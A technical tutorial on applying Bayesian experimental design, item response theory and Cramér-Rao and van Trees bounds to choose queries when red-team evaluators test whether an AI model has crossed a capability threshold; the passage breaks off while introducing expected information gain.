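# Choosing red-team queries with Bayesian experimental design and Cramér-Rao bounds

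## The problem and the statistical ideas it needs

Red-teaming means testing an AI model with prompts and tasks meant to bring out dangerous behaviour or abilities. Bayesian experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements when each one uses limited resources. Cramér-Rao bounds are mathematical limits on how precise an estimate from a given set of measurements can be. Both are relevant to a problem that evaluators of AI models now regularly face. An evaluator can send only a few hundred queries to a new model, and must then decide whether it has passed a capability threshold, which is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires a decision or a safeguard.

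The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists such thresholds among the core components of the safety frameworks that the forum's member companies publish. Companies use capability assessments to help judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and reaching one triggers extra scrutiny or safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls them Critical Capability Levels and sets them for areas such as cyber attacks and chemical or biological threats.

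In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model has passed a safety threshold. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety policy, it wrote that its models had in some cases clearly approached the policy's thresholds, but that it had "substantial uncertainty" about whether they had passed them. Its models did well on most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not support a strong argument that it was high either. Some of this uncertainty is about what the tests measure, and choosing better queries will not remove it. Statistics can help with the uncertainty that comes from having few answers.

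The number of queries stays small because answers can be expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, the average task cost about $48 and took 94 minutes. Three hundred such tasks would cost roughly $14,500 and take almost twenty days if run one after another. Time matters because an evaluator who waits for each answer before choosing the next query cannot run everything in parallel. Costs vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for putting one agent through eight whole benchmarks, while the one-off, real-world trials surveyed in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars. Single chat prompts are far cheaper, but a full pass over modern safety benchmarks takes around 100,000 responses, according to *Efficient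 Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026).

### Queries, item banks and the response model

A query, called an item in educational testing, is one prompt or task whose outcome the evaluator can score. It may be a harmful request, a question about virology or a hacking exercise that runs for hours. An item bank is the pool of queries the evaluator chooses from. Spagliardi and colleagues treated six public safety benchmarks as item banks, including 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people, 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, and 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to bioweapons.

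A pool becomes a usable bank once every query in it comes with numbers that describe how models of different strength respond to it. Those numbers belong to a response model, a formula for the probability of each outcome. The usual choice is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the tested model's ability, a number for its level on the capability in question. The difficulty b is the ability at which a model passes the query half the time. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. The formula uses ability and difficulty only through their difference, so both are on the same scale. With a = 1, a model one unit above a query's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and one a unit below passes it 27% of the time.

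The meaning of a high θ depends on which outcome counts as a success, though the algebra is the same either way. Studies of safety benchmarks often count a safe reply as a success, so a high θ means a well-behaved model. For a capability threshold, it is natural to count completing the dangerous task as a success, which makes a high θ the worrying result.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this formula to eight safety benchmarks with 192 language models as the test-takers. They rejected the simpler Rasch model, which gives every query the same discrimination, on all eight benchmarks, and the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each one. A richer model, which adds a chance of guessing right, improved one standard measure of fit on a single benchmark and another on none. The two-parameter model is therefore a reasonable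 default, though the choice is worth rechecking for multiple-choice banks, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

Estimates of a and b are less reliable when the test-takers are a couple of hundred models rather than thousands of students. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating queries according to one half, and refitted them on the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those queries kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical penalty on extreme values raised the figure to 68%, but even then, part of the top queries' apparent discrimination was due to chance.

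### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose that the bank is ready and a new model arrives. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses what is known before any answers come in. The running example from here on uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cut score c, the point on the ability scale that stands for the capability threshold, is 1, and queries have a = 1 unless stated otherwise. (How anyone gets from a written threshold to a number like c belongs with the decision itself.)

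The prior's mean of 0 and variance of 1 are conventions. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that shifting and stretching the ability scale leaves every predicted answer unchanged if a and b are adjusted to match. Psychometricians therefore normally fix the scale by giving ability mean 0 and variance 1 in the population of test-takers. On that scale, a cut score of 1 lies one standard deviation above the average of the models used to calibrate the bank. A new frontier model will often be stronger than that average, so an evaluator might well prefer a prior with a higher mean. The standard prior keeps the arithmetic easy to follow, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it too.

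The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers as a function of θ. It is the product of a factor P for each success and 1 − P for each failure, where P is the response model's probability of success on that query. The posterior is the distribution over θ after the answers. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so abilities that make the observed answers more probable gain weight relative to the others.

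In the running example, the prior gives a 16% chance that the model is above the cut score. If the evaluator asks one query with difficulty 1, the model's chance of success, averaged over the prior, is 30%. A success raises the probability that the model is above the cut score to about 33%, and a failure lowers it to about 9%. One answer changes the estimate noticeably but doesn't settle whether the model is above the cut score, so the evaluator needs to know how much information each further query can add.

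### Fisher information

Fisher information is the standard measure of how much a small change in ability θ changes the probabilities of the answers. It is the squared slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ, averaged over the answers that a model of ability θ might give.

For the two-parameter model the calculation takes three lines. Write y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure, so that the log-likelihood of one answer is y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P). The slope of P itself is aP(1 − P), and substituting it makes the slope of the log-likelihood a(y − P). The average of (y − P)² is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, P(1 − P). Hence

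I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, which happens exactly when the query's difficulty equals the model's ability. The information is then a²/4.

| θ − b | P(success), a = 1 | Information, a = 1 | P(success), a = 2 | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.119 | 0.420 |
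| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.881 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.982 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.998 | 0.010 |

A query that the model is nearly sure to pass or nearly sure to fail carries little information, because the evaluator could have guessed the result. With a = 1, a query three units off target provides less than a fifth of the information of a well-matched one. Doubling the discrimination to a = 2 quadruples the peak information but also narrows the peak, so at a distance of two units the more discriminating query is already the worse choice. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, point out that as a grows without limit, the information falls to zero everywhere except at b = θ. A query with very high discrimination is therefore useful mainly when the evaluator already has a rough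 estimate of θ.

Information from separate queries adds up if the answers are independent given ability. A hundred queries with a = 1 can therefore supply at most 25 units, and only if every query's difficulty matches the ability θ. The inverse of the total is a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, and the posterior Cramér-Rao bound gives a similar limit on squared error averaged over the prior. The formula is awkward to use for planning a test because the information depends on θ, which the evaluator does not know. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to classical methods generally.

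### Two meanings of "the model's parameters"

In machine learning, a model's parameters are its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The language models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested had between one billion and about a trillion of them. In the statistics of testing, the parameter to estimate is θ, a single number that summarises how the model does on one kind of task. (The a and b of each query are parameters as well, but they describe the query.)

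The evaluator uses the 300 answers to estimate θ, not the network's trillion weights, which nobody could recover from so few answers. The evaluator usually has no access to the weights, and two networks with entirely different weights can have the same θ. The Fisher information above is one number per query because θ is one number. For a network's weights, it would be a matrix with a row and a column for every weight.

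A single θ can represent only one capability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks and found that one common factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) calibrated their banks on 102 earlier language models and got worse results with a single ability scale across six general benchmarks than with a separate scale for each. An evaluator with thresholds for hacking and for biology will probably need two banks and two values of θ.

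### Where the methods come from

Optimal design is the theory of arranging experiments so that the estimates are as precise as possible. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) traces it back to work by Smith in 1918 and dates its modern form to Kiefer in 1959. Between those dates, according to *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), Ronald Fisher and his collaborators developed designs for agricultural trials, and Abraham Wald formally defined a design's efficiency in 1943. The Bayesian branch starts with *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), in which Lindley used Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty from communication theory to score an experiment by how much it teaches about an unknown quantity. The same idea is now called expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a query should bring. Lindley meant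 it for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", so it is an imperfect fit for an evaluator who must decide whether a threshold has been met.

Educational testing developed similar ideas. Georg Rasch published his one-parameter model in 1960, and Allan Birnbaum published a two-parameter version in 1968. In 1971 Frederic Lord proposed tests that adapt to the person taking them, using a statistical method for locating an unknown point through successive trials. By 1980 Lord had arrived at the rule that still dominates the field, which is to give the test-taker the item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of ability. Computerized adaptive testing then spread to large examinations such as the GRE and the GMAT, where it gives candidates fewer questions that are far too easy or too hard for them. Hofmann and colleagues applied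 Lord's rule to language models almost unchanged, and Spagliardi and colleagues extended that method to safety benchmarks.

### What the classical theory assumes

The formulas above come with conditions that psychometricians worked out for people sitting an exam.

- Ability is fixed. θ has one value, and it stays the same from the first query to the last.
- Answers are independent given ability. Once θ and the chosen query are known, earlier queries and answers make no difference to the chance of success. Psychometricians call this local independence.
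- The response model is correct. The logistic formula describes how the tested model really answers, and the a and b of every query in the bank are known.

When queries are selected adaptively, so that the tenth depends on the first nine answers, the answers are no longer independent of one another, as Chen and colleagues note. *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (Li and Zhao, 2024) states the weaker condition that, given the past, the next answer depends only on θ and the query just chosen. This is enough to keep the likelihood a simple product, and the posterior follows as before. The usual large-sample theory needs a new proof, which Chang and Ying supplied for the two-parameter model, provided that discriminations stay within fixed limits.

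All of these conditions are harder to meet in red-teaming than in an exam. An attack that builds up over several turns works because earlier prompts change later answers. A developer can replace the model behind an interface during a test. On the response model, Chen and colleagues observe that item response models typically fail tests of fit on real data once the sample is reasonably large. They mean data from people, for whom psychometricians have had half a century to refine the formulas.

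## Calculating the smallest error a query budget allows

Before sending any queries, an evaluator can calculate a lower bound on the error in the estimate of θ. The calculation requires only the prior, the response model and the number of queries. The bound holds for any method of estimating θ from the answers.

### The ordinary Cramér-Rao bound

Rao in 1945 and Cramér in 1946 independently proposed the classical limit. Let T be an estimator, meaning any recipe that turns the answers into a number for θ, and let Iₙ(θ) be the total Fisher information in n answers. If T is unbiased, so that its average over many repeated tests of the same model equals θ, then

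Var(T) ≥ 1 / Iₙ(θ)

Most practical estimators have some bias. Write B(θ) for the average of T minus θ, and B′(θ) for its slope. Tarima and Flournoy (2022), in *The Cost of Sequential Adaptation and the Lower Bound*, give the version that allows for it:

E[(T − θ)²] ≥ (1 + B′(θ))² / Iₙ(θ) + B(θ)²

Neither form helps much in planning a test. An estimator that always returns 0 has bias B(θ) = −θ, so B′(θ) = −1 and the information term vanishes. Its estimate is exact for a model with θ = 0 but very wrong when θ is far from 0. Requiring an unbiased estimator doesn't solve the problem, because none exists when the answers are yes or no. A test of n queries has at most 2ⁿ patterns of answers, so T takes finitely many values and its average can't exceed the largest of them, while θ can be arbitrarily large.

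### Deriving the posterior bound

Averaging the squared error over the prior as well as over the answers avoids this problem. The average then includes the errors that a guess suited to one ability makes at all the others. Van Trees published the resulting inequality in 1968. Gassiat and Stoltz (2024) write in *The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam* that few statisticians knew of it until Gill and Levit drew attention to its uses in 1995.

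Write p(θ) for the prior density and L(y | θ) for the likelihood of the full set of answers y. Their product f(y, θ) is the joint density of ability and answers. Its score S is the slope of log f with respect to θ:

S = p′(θ)/p(θ) + ∂ log L(y | θ)/∂θ

**Integration by parts.** Multiply the error T − θ by the score and take the average. Since S times f is just the slope of f, this average is the sum over all y of

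∫ (T(y) − θ) ∂f/∂θ dθ = [(T(y) − θ) f] + ∫ f dθ

The estimate T(y) depends on the answers and not on θ, so T(y) − θ has slope −1 in θ, which gives the integral of f on the right. The square bracket is the value at the upper edge of the ability range minus the value at the lower edge, and it is zero if the prior falls to zero at both edges. Summing the remaining integral over all y gives the total probability, 1, so E[(T − θ)S] = 1 for every estimator.

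**Cauchy-Schwarz.** The square of an average product is never larger than the product of the average squares. Therefore

1 ≤ E[(T − θ)²] · E[S²]

**Splitting the score.** Squaring S gives a prior part, an answer part and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because at any fixed θ the slope of the log-likelihood has mean zero. (In the two-parameter model that slope is a sum of terms a(y − P), and y is P on average.) The prior part is J = E[(p′(θ)/p(θ))²], known as the prior information, and the answer part is the Fisher information averaged over the prior. This gives the posterior Cramér-Rao bound:

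E[(T − θ)²] ≥ 1 / (J + E[Iₙ(θ)])

For a normal prior, J is one over the prior variance, so J = 1 in the running example. The prior therefore provides as much information as four perfectly matched queries with a = 1.

Gassiat and Stoltz also prove a slightly stronger version, in which an estimator whose errors average to δ over the prior has at least δ² added to its mean squared error. They need only mild conditions:

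- The prior has a reasonably smooth density, and J is finite.
- That density falls to zero at any finite edge of the ability range.
- The probability of each answer varies smoothly with θ, and the average information is finite.

A normal prior has no finite edges and the logistic curve is smooth, so the running example meets all of them.

### Why adaptive selection leaves the bound intact

The derivation so far assumed a fixed list of queries. In an adaptive test, the next query is chosen using earlier answers, which depend on θ, so the choice of queries might provide extra information about θ that the formula misses.

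It doesn't, and the likelihood shows why. Let r(qₖ | history) be the probability that the selection rule picks query qₖ after the history so far. Most rules are deterministic, in which case r is 1 for the chosen query and 0 for the others. The probability of the whole record of queries and answers is a product over the steps k = 1 to n:

∏ r(qₖ | history) · P(yₖ | θ, qₖ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the slope with respect to θ removes every r term, because the rule looks at past data and has no access to θ. The remaining slope has the same form as in a fixed test, with one term aₖ(yₖ − Pₖ) per query. Each of these terms has mean zero given the history, as Li and Zhao show for adaptive experiments in general, so the products of different terms average to zero and only the squares survive. The information is therefore

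E[Iₙ] = E[I(θ; q₁) + I(θ; q₂) + … + I(θ; qₙ)]

where the average runs over abilities and over all the paths that the rule might take. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, use a sum of the same kind for machines whose inputs depend on earlier measurements. Random choices do no harm either. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) states the van Trees inequality for estimators that use extra random numbers, which leave the Fisher information unchanged if they are independent of the data.

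In the running example, a first query with difficulty 0 and a = 1 has an average information of 0.207. A success moves the posterior mean to 0.41, and a failure moves it to −0.41. If the evaluator sets the second query's difficulty to the new mean, its average information is 0.212 after either outcome. The bound on mean squared error after two queries is then 1/(1 + 0.207 + 0.212), or about 0.70. A second query at difficulty 0 would have added 0.207, so adapting gains very little at this early stage.

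The argument fails if the person choosing queries knows something about θ that is not in the record. Suppose a colleague has seen the model's results on another hacking test and nudges the evaluator towards harder tasks. The choice of tasks then carries information about ability. The remedy is to put the colleague's knowledge into the prior. (The sum also relies on local independence, which multi-turn attacks violate.)

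Li and Zhao prove a matching result for the ordinary bound. Their lemma covers any unbiased estimator with finite variance and any rule that chooses experiments from past data. For a single ability it reads

Var(T) ≥ 1 / (n · Σⱼ wⱼ Iⱼ(θ))

where wⱼ is the expected share of the n queries that go to query j. An adaptive test thus faces the same limit as a fixed test with the same average mix of queries. No rule can extract more information per query than the best query in the bank offers at the true θ, so adaptation helps only by finding good queries when θ is unknown. For yes-or-no answers the lemma is best read as a large-sample benchmark, given that exactly unbiased estimators don't exist there. Li and Zhao point out themselves that the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the observed answers most probable, need not be unbiased.

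The number of queries may also depend on the answers. If the evaluator stops after a random number N, the sum runs up to N, and perfectly matched queries with a = 1 give a bound of 1/(1 + E[N]/4). The evaluator can stop early on easy cases, but the average number of queries still has to be large enough for the bound to allow the target error.

### Posteriors stay valid, and ordinary intervals may not

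The same cancellation keeps the posterior correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the record. The r factors in that probability are the same for every θ, so they cancel when the evaluator rescales the posterior to sum to one. *Adaptive transmission for radar arrays using Weiss-Weinstein bounds* (Greiff, Mateos-Núñez and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a radar that chooses each transmission based on earlier echoes. The radar's posterior is exactly what Bayes' rule would give if the same transmissions had been fixed in advance.

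Data-dependent stopping works the same way. Tarima and Flournoy compare three experiments with normally distributed data. One has a fixed sample size, and the other two stop early if the standardised mean of the first batch exceeds a threshold, which is 1.96 in one and 2.78 in the other. If all three run to the end and produce the same data, they have the same likelihood function, so the same prior gives the same posterior in each.

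Stopping rules do affect classical confidence intervals, because their guarantee concerns repeated tests at a fixed θ, and a stopping rule changes which records those repetitions produce. In the smallest case in Tarima and Flournoy's paper, the experimenter draws one observation from a normal distribution with variance 1, stops if it exceeds 1.96, and otherwise draws a second. The usual estimate is the mean of the observations. If the true mean is 0, that estimate is too high by 0.03 on average. If the true mean is 1.96, it is too high by 0.20 on average, because a high first value ends the experiment before a second observation can offset it. Tarima and Flournoy note that under such rules the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, also contains the true mean less often than stated.

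A 95% Bayesian posterior interval contains θ in 95% of cases when the abilities come from the prior and the response model is right, but its coverage at a particular θ can be higher or lower. Tarima and Flournoy list the lack of control over false positives among the known drawbacks of unadjusted Bayesian procedures. If a regulator wants a fixed limit on false alarms for models just below the threshold, the posterior alone does not provide it. Li and Zhao justify ordinary normal intervals under their adaptive rules, but only for large samples, and a few dozen answers may not be enough.

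### Sixty queries, or fifteen

Suppose the evaluator wants a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.25. A model half a unit above the cut score would then be two standard deviations from it. Half a unit is a modest difference in behaviour. A model with θ = 1.5 passes queries of difficulty 1 about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a model at the cut score.

With n perfectly matched queries of a = 1, each worth 1/4 unit of information,

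standard deviation of the error ≥ 1 / √(1 + n/4)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.25 gives 1 + n/4 = 16, so n = 60. With a = 2, each matched query provides a full unit of information, so the condition becomes 1 + n = 16 and 15 queries are enough. At the $48 and 94 minutes of an average task in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 60 queries would cost about $2,900 and take almost four days if run one after another, while 15 would cost $720 and take about a day. Finding more discriminating queries can therefore save a lot of money and time, provided they really are more discriminating. Halving the error again, to 0.125, takes over four times as many queries, at least 252 with a = 1 or 63 with a = 2.

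Real runs need more queries than this because the evaluator doesn't know θ at the start and so can't match the queries to it. If the evaluator has to fix the whole list in advance, queries with a = 1 provide at most 0.207 units of information each on average, with every difficulty set to the prior mean of 0. The minimum then rises from 60 queries to 73. For a = 2, the average is 0.606 units and the minimum rises from 15 to 25. This increase is proportionally much larger because steep queries provide much less information when their difficulty is far from θ.

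| Queries | a = 1, matched to θ | a = 1, fixed in advance | a = 2, matched to θ | a = 2, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

*Lower bounds on the standard deviation of the error, for a standard normal prior.*

An adaptive test falls in between. A rough calculation, which treats the posterior as normal throughout and places each query at its current mean, gives an error of 0.25 after about 63 queries with a = 1 and about 18 with a = 2. Most of the loss comes from the first few queries, before the evaluator knows roughly where the model is.

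That calculation assumes the bank has a good query at every difficulty, which is optimistic for a frontier model stronger than the models used to calibrate the bank. If every available query is two units too easy, the evaluator needs at least 143 queries with a = 1 and at least 213 with a = 2. The evaluator would then do better to write harder queries than to run more of the old ones.

We can use these numbers to rule out a budget, but not to show that one is sufficient. With a = 1 and a standard normal prior, 40 queries can't bring the posterior standard deviation below 0.30, so a reported value of 0.25 must be a mistake. After 60 queries, the bound no longer rules out 0.25, but the actual value may be higher. This distinction is easy to miss because testing software often prints a "standard error" that is one over the square root of the estimated information. This is the bound with the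 estimate plugged in, and it measures accuracy only to the extent that the estimator comes close to the bound and the response model is correct. If the response model is wrong, the real error can be far larger than the printed one.

### When the bound is far too optimistic

The gap between the bound and the real error depends on the test. For a single query with a = 1 and difficulty 0, the bound is almost exact. The bound on mean squared error and the error achieved by the best estimator, the posterior mean, are both 0.829 to three decimal places.

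The bound falls well below the real error when queries are steep and answers are few. With a = 10, the bound for the same single query is 0.20, but the posterior mean has a mean squared error of 0.38. As a grows, the bound goes to zero but the real error does not, because the evaluator can learn at most which half of the prior θ is in from one yes-or-no answer, and that still leaves a mean squared error of 0.36. In general, n such answers can separate at most 2ⁿ groups of abilities, however much Fisher information the formula assigns to them.

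The bound can also be far below the real error when the posterior has several peaks. The logistic model with a normal prior always gives a single peak, but a response model that allows for guessing can give more than one, and so can a different prior. For example, an evaluator might think that a new model is equally likely to be a small update with ability near 0 or a large advance with ability near 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each value. The prior information is about 25, so before any query the bound on the standard deviation is 0.2, while the real standard deviation is 1.02. The formula reflects the width of each peak but ignores the uncertainty over which peak is right, which the evaluator must resolve to tell whether the model is above a cut score of 1.

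Engineers have studied this failure for decades because radar signals often produce false peaks. *Statistics of the MLE and Approximate Upper and Lower Bounds* (2014) describes three regimes. When the data are very noisy, the estimate is little better than a random guess within the range of possible values. When the data are clean, the error reaches the Cramér-Rao bound. In between, accuracy falls sharply as noise increases. A short red-team test may well be outside the clean regime, especially if its prior has two peaks.

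The formula is invalid for priors with hard edges, because the boundary term in its derivation no longer vanishes. For example, a uniform prior from −2 to 2 has a flat density, so the formula would give J = 0 and imply a mean squared error of at least 4 after one matched query with a = 1. Yet an evaluator who makes no queries and always guesses 0 has a mean squared error of 1.33. One remedy is to use a prior that falls to zero at the edges. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* uses a squared cosine, which has J = 2.47 on the range from −2 to 2. *Optimal Low-Rank Quantum State Tomography with Bounded-Sample Joint Measurements* (2026) likewise keeps its prior strictly inside the permitted range. *The augmented van Trees inequality* (2026) extends the bound to priors that do not vanish at their edges, and the extended bound is also tighter for any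 fixed prior.

### Weiss-Weinstein and Ziv-Zakai bounds

The posterior Cramér-Rao bound uses slopes, so it reflects only whether the data can distinguish θ from values very close to it. Two other families of bounds also compare values of θ that are far apart.

The Weiss-Weinstein bound keeps the Cauchy-Schwarz step but replaces the slope of the joint density with a comparison between its values at θ and at points a finite distance δ away. *Bayesian Bounds on Parameter Estimation Accuracy*, which deals with gravitational-wave signals, calls δ a test point. The best δ gives the highest bound, and as δ shrinks to zero the result becomes the posterior Cramér-Rao bound. *Global Bounds beyond Local Quantum Metrology* (2026) obtains the van Trees inequality as a similar limit of a wider family of bounds. Finite steps also avoid most of the problems at the edges of the prior's range. *A class of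 Weiss-Weinstein bounds and its relationship with the Bobrovsky-Mayer-Wolf-Zakai bounds* (Chaumette, Renaux and El Korso, 2016) describes a class that needs essentially no conditions on that range and illustrates it with a uniform prior.

Ziv-Zakai bounds start from hypothesis testing, as *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (Dytso, Fauß and Poor, 2020) explains in its survey of the families of bounds. An accurate estimate of θ could be used to decide between two candidate abilities, so if even the best possible test often picks the wrong one, no estimate can be accurate. In the two-peaked example, a majority vote over five queries of difficulty 1 picks the wrong peak about one time in eight. Each such mistake produces an error of about 2, which a Ziv-Zakai bound takes into account.

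The Ziv-Zakai and Weiss-Weinstein bounds are still only lower bounds. *Non-asymptotic quantum metrology* (2019) notes that the Ziv-Zakai bound is not tight in general, and that there is no guarantee that any estimator can reach the Weiss-Weinstein bound with a finite number of measurements. Both bounds also take more work to compute. Greiff and colleagues choose each radar setting by minimising a Weiss-Weinstein bound, which requires a search over test points for every setting they consider.

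For one ability and yes-or-no answers, simulation is usually simpler. The evaluator draws a θ from the prior, generates answers from the response model, runs the selection rule and estimator as planned, and records the squared error. Averaging the squared errors from a few thousand repetitions on a laptop gives the expected error of that test, whereas a bound gives only a lower limit on it. However, the simulated answers follow the assumed formula, and the real model's answers may not.

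## Choosing the next query

To get near the lowest error the bound allows, the evaluator has to pick good queries without knowing θ. Usually, the evaluator scores every unused query in the bank, sends the one with the best score, updates the posterior with the answer, and repeats. This selection is greedy because the scores account only for the next step. The methods below use different scores, and the choice of score matters most in the first few rounds.

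### Fisher information at the current estimate

Lord's rule from educational testing scores a query by its Fisher information at the current estimate θ̂:

score = a²P(1 − P), with P calculated at θ̂

For a bank of 1,000 queries, this means evaluating a short formula 1,000 times, which takes a laptop a tiny fraction of a second. The estimate can be the maximum-likelihood value or the posterior mean. The posterior mean is safer early in a test, because if a model has passed every query so far, the likelihood keeps rising with θ and there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

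The rule's weakness is that it treats θ̂ as the true value of θ. Rainforth and colleagues point out that this makes the running total of information inconsistent. Fisher information adds up over queries only while the estimate stays fixed, so each time θ̂ changes, the information credited to every earlier query changes too.

### Fisher information averaged over the posterior

The obvious repair is to average the information over every ability that is still plausible:

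score = ∫ a²P(θ)(1 − P(θ)) p(θ | history) dθ

When there is only one ability θ, the evaluator can replace the integral with a sum over a grid of, say, 200 values of θ. A bank of 1,000 queries then needs 200,000 evaluations per round, which takes far less computation than generating a single answer from the tested model.

Averaging information over the posterior can reverse the ranking of two queries. Suppose the posterior for the model's ability θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A query with a = 1 and difficulty 0 has information 0.25 at the estimate θ = 0, while one with a = 4 and difficulty 1.5 has only 0.04, because a model with that ability would almost certainly fail it. Averaged over the posterior, the first query scores 0.21 and the second 0.57. The second scores higher because there is a fair chance that θ is close to 1.5, where that query is extremely informative.

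This average is also the term that a new query adds to the denominator of the posterior Cramér-Rao bound. Choosing the query with the highest average therefore minimizes the bound after the next answer. This may not minimize the actual error, which can be well above the bound.

### Several abilities at once

An evaluator who tests for hacking and biology together has two abilities to estimate, and a task may draw on both. Each query then has a list of discriminations **a**, one per ability, and its Fisher information is a matrix, P(1 − P)**aa**ᵀ. Queries can no longer be ranked until something reduces the matrix to a single number. Two standard choices start from the total information M, which includes the information in the prior:

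- D-optimality maximises the determinant of M. This makes the region of plausible abilities as small as possible in volume.
- A-optimality minimises the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the inverse of M. This makes the sum of the variances as small as possible.

For the logistic model, the D-optimal next query is the one with the largest P(1 − P)**a**ᵀΣ**a**, where Σ is the inverse of M. The factor **a**ᵀΣ**a** is roughly the posterior variance of the log-odds that the model will pass, so the method favours queries whose outcome depends on something the evaluator doesn't yet know. Overstall (2020), in *Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments*, notes that for large samples, D-optimality averaged over the prior approximates the Bayesian criterion of expected information gain, and A-optimality averaged over the prior approximates that of expected squared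 error.

Maximising the trace of the information matrix is fast because it avoids a matrix inverse, but it can favour areas the evaluator already knows well. Suppose the posterior variance is 0.1 for hacking and 0.5 for biology, and the bank has well-matched hacking tasks with a = 1.5 and biology tasks with a = 1. A hacking task adds 0.56 to the trace and a biology task adds 0.25, so the trace criterion selects hacking. It will keep selecting hacking for as long as matched tasks last, because the amount added does not depend on what the evaluator already knows. D-optimality selects biology, because a biology task multiplies the determinant by 1.125, compared with 1.056 for a hacking task. A-optimality also selects biology, because a biology task reduces the summed variance by 0.056, compared with 0.005 for a hacking task.

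The trace also depends on the units. If the evaluator measures biology ability in units twice as large, the biology tasks have a = 2 and add 1.0 to the trace, so the criterion now picks biology every time, even though the model and the tasks haven't changed. Changing the units doesn't affect the choice under D-optimality.

*Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie, 2019) shows both problems in worked examples. In one, an experimenter divides a fixed time between two counts, each of which measures a different parameter. The trace criterion gives all the time to the count with the higher rate, which leaves the other parameter unmeasured. Changing the units can move all the time to the other count. The determinant criterion and expected information gain both divide the time equally. In another example, the experimenter chooses when to take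 15 blood samples during a day to estimate three parameters that describe how the body processes a drug. The trace criterion always put all 15 samples at around hour 12, although three parameters can't be recovered from a single time point. The determinant criterion spread the samples over three times.

Overstall explains that this happens because, for a broad family of models that includes logistic regression, the trace is a sum of separate contributions from each measurement. The best design by this measure therefore repeats the measurement with the highest contribution, and it can include different measurements only if they tie for highest. In a logistic example with five unknown parameters, a numerical search found only two tied settings, so no trace-optimal design could identify all five parameters. This does no harm if the experimenter's aim is to gain Fisher information, Overstall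 adds, but an evaluator with two capability thresholds has a different aim.

Prangle and colleagues derive the determinant from a game. The experimenter picks a design, and an opponent then rescales the parameters in whatever linear way makes the design look worst. The experimenter's best strategy is to maximise the determinant of the average information matrix, because the opponent can exploit any combination of parameters that the design neglects. This is also faster than optimising information gain directly. In the blood-sample problem, a run took 1.4 seconds, while two methods that optimise information gain directly ran for 36 seconds and over two hours without fully converging.

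With a single ability, there is no second parameter to neglect, but units can still matter. If the evaluator converts θ to a nonlinear scale, such as the percentage of a reference test that the model would pass, the averaged score weights ability levels differently and its ranking of queries can change. The ranking at a single point θ̂ doesn't change, because the conversion multiplies every query's information by the same factor.

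### Expected information gain

Lindley's criterion works with entropy instead of slopes. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer with success probability p is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no answer, where p is the probability of yes, is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit, at p = ½. The nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.

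Expected information gain is the average fall in the entropy of θ when the answer arrives. Calculating it that way would mean finding a new posterior for each possible answer. Fortunately, the information that an answer gives about θ equals the information that θ gives about the answer, so the same number comes from

gain = h(P̄) − average of h(P(θ))

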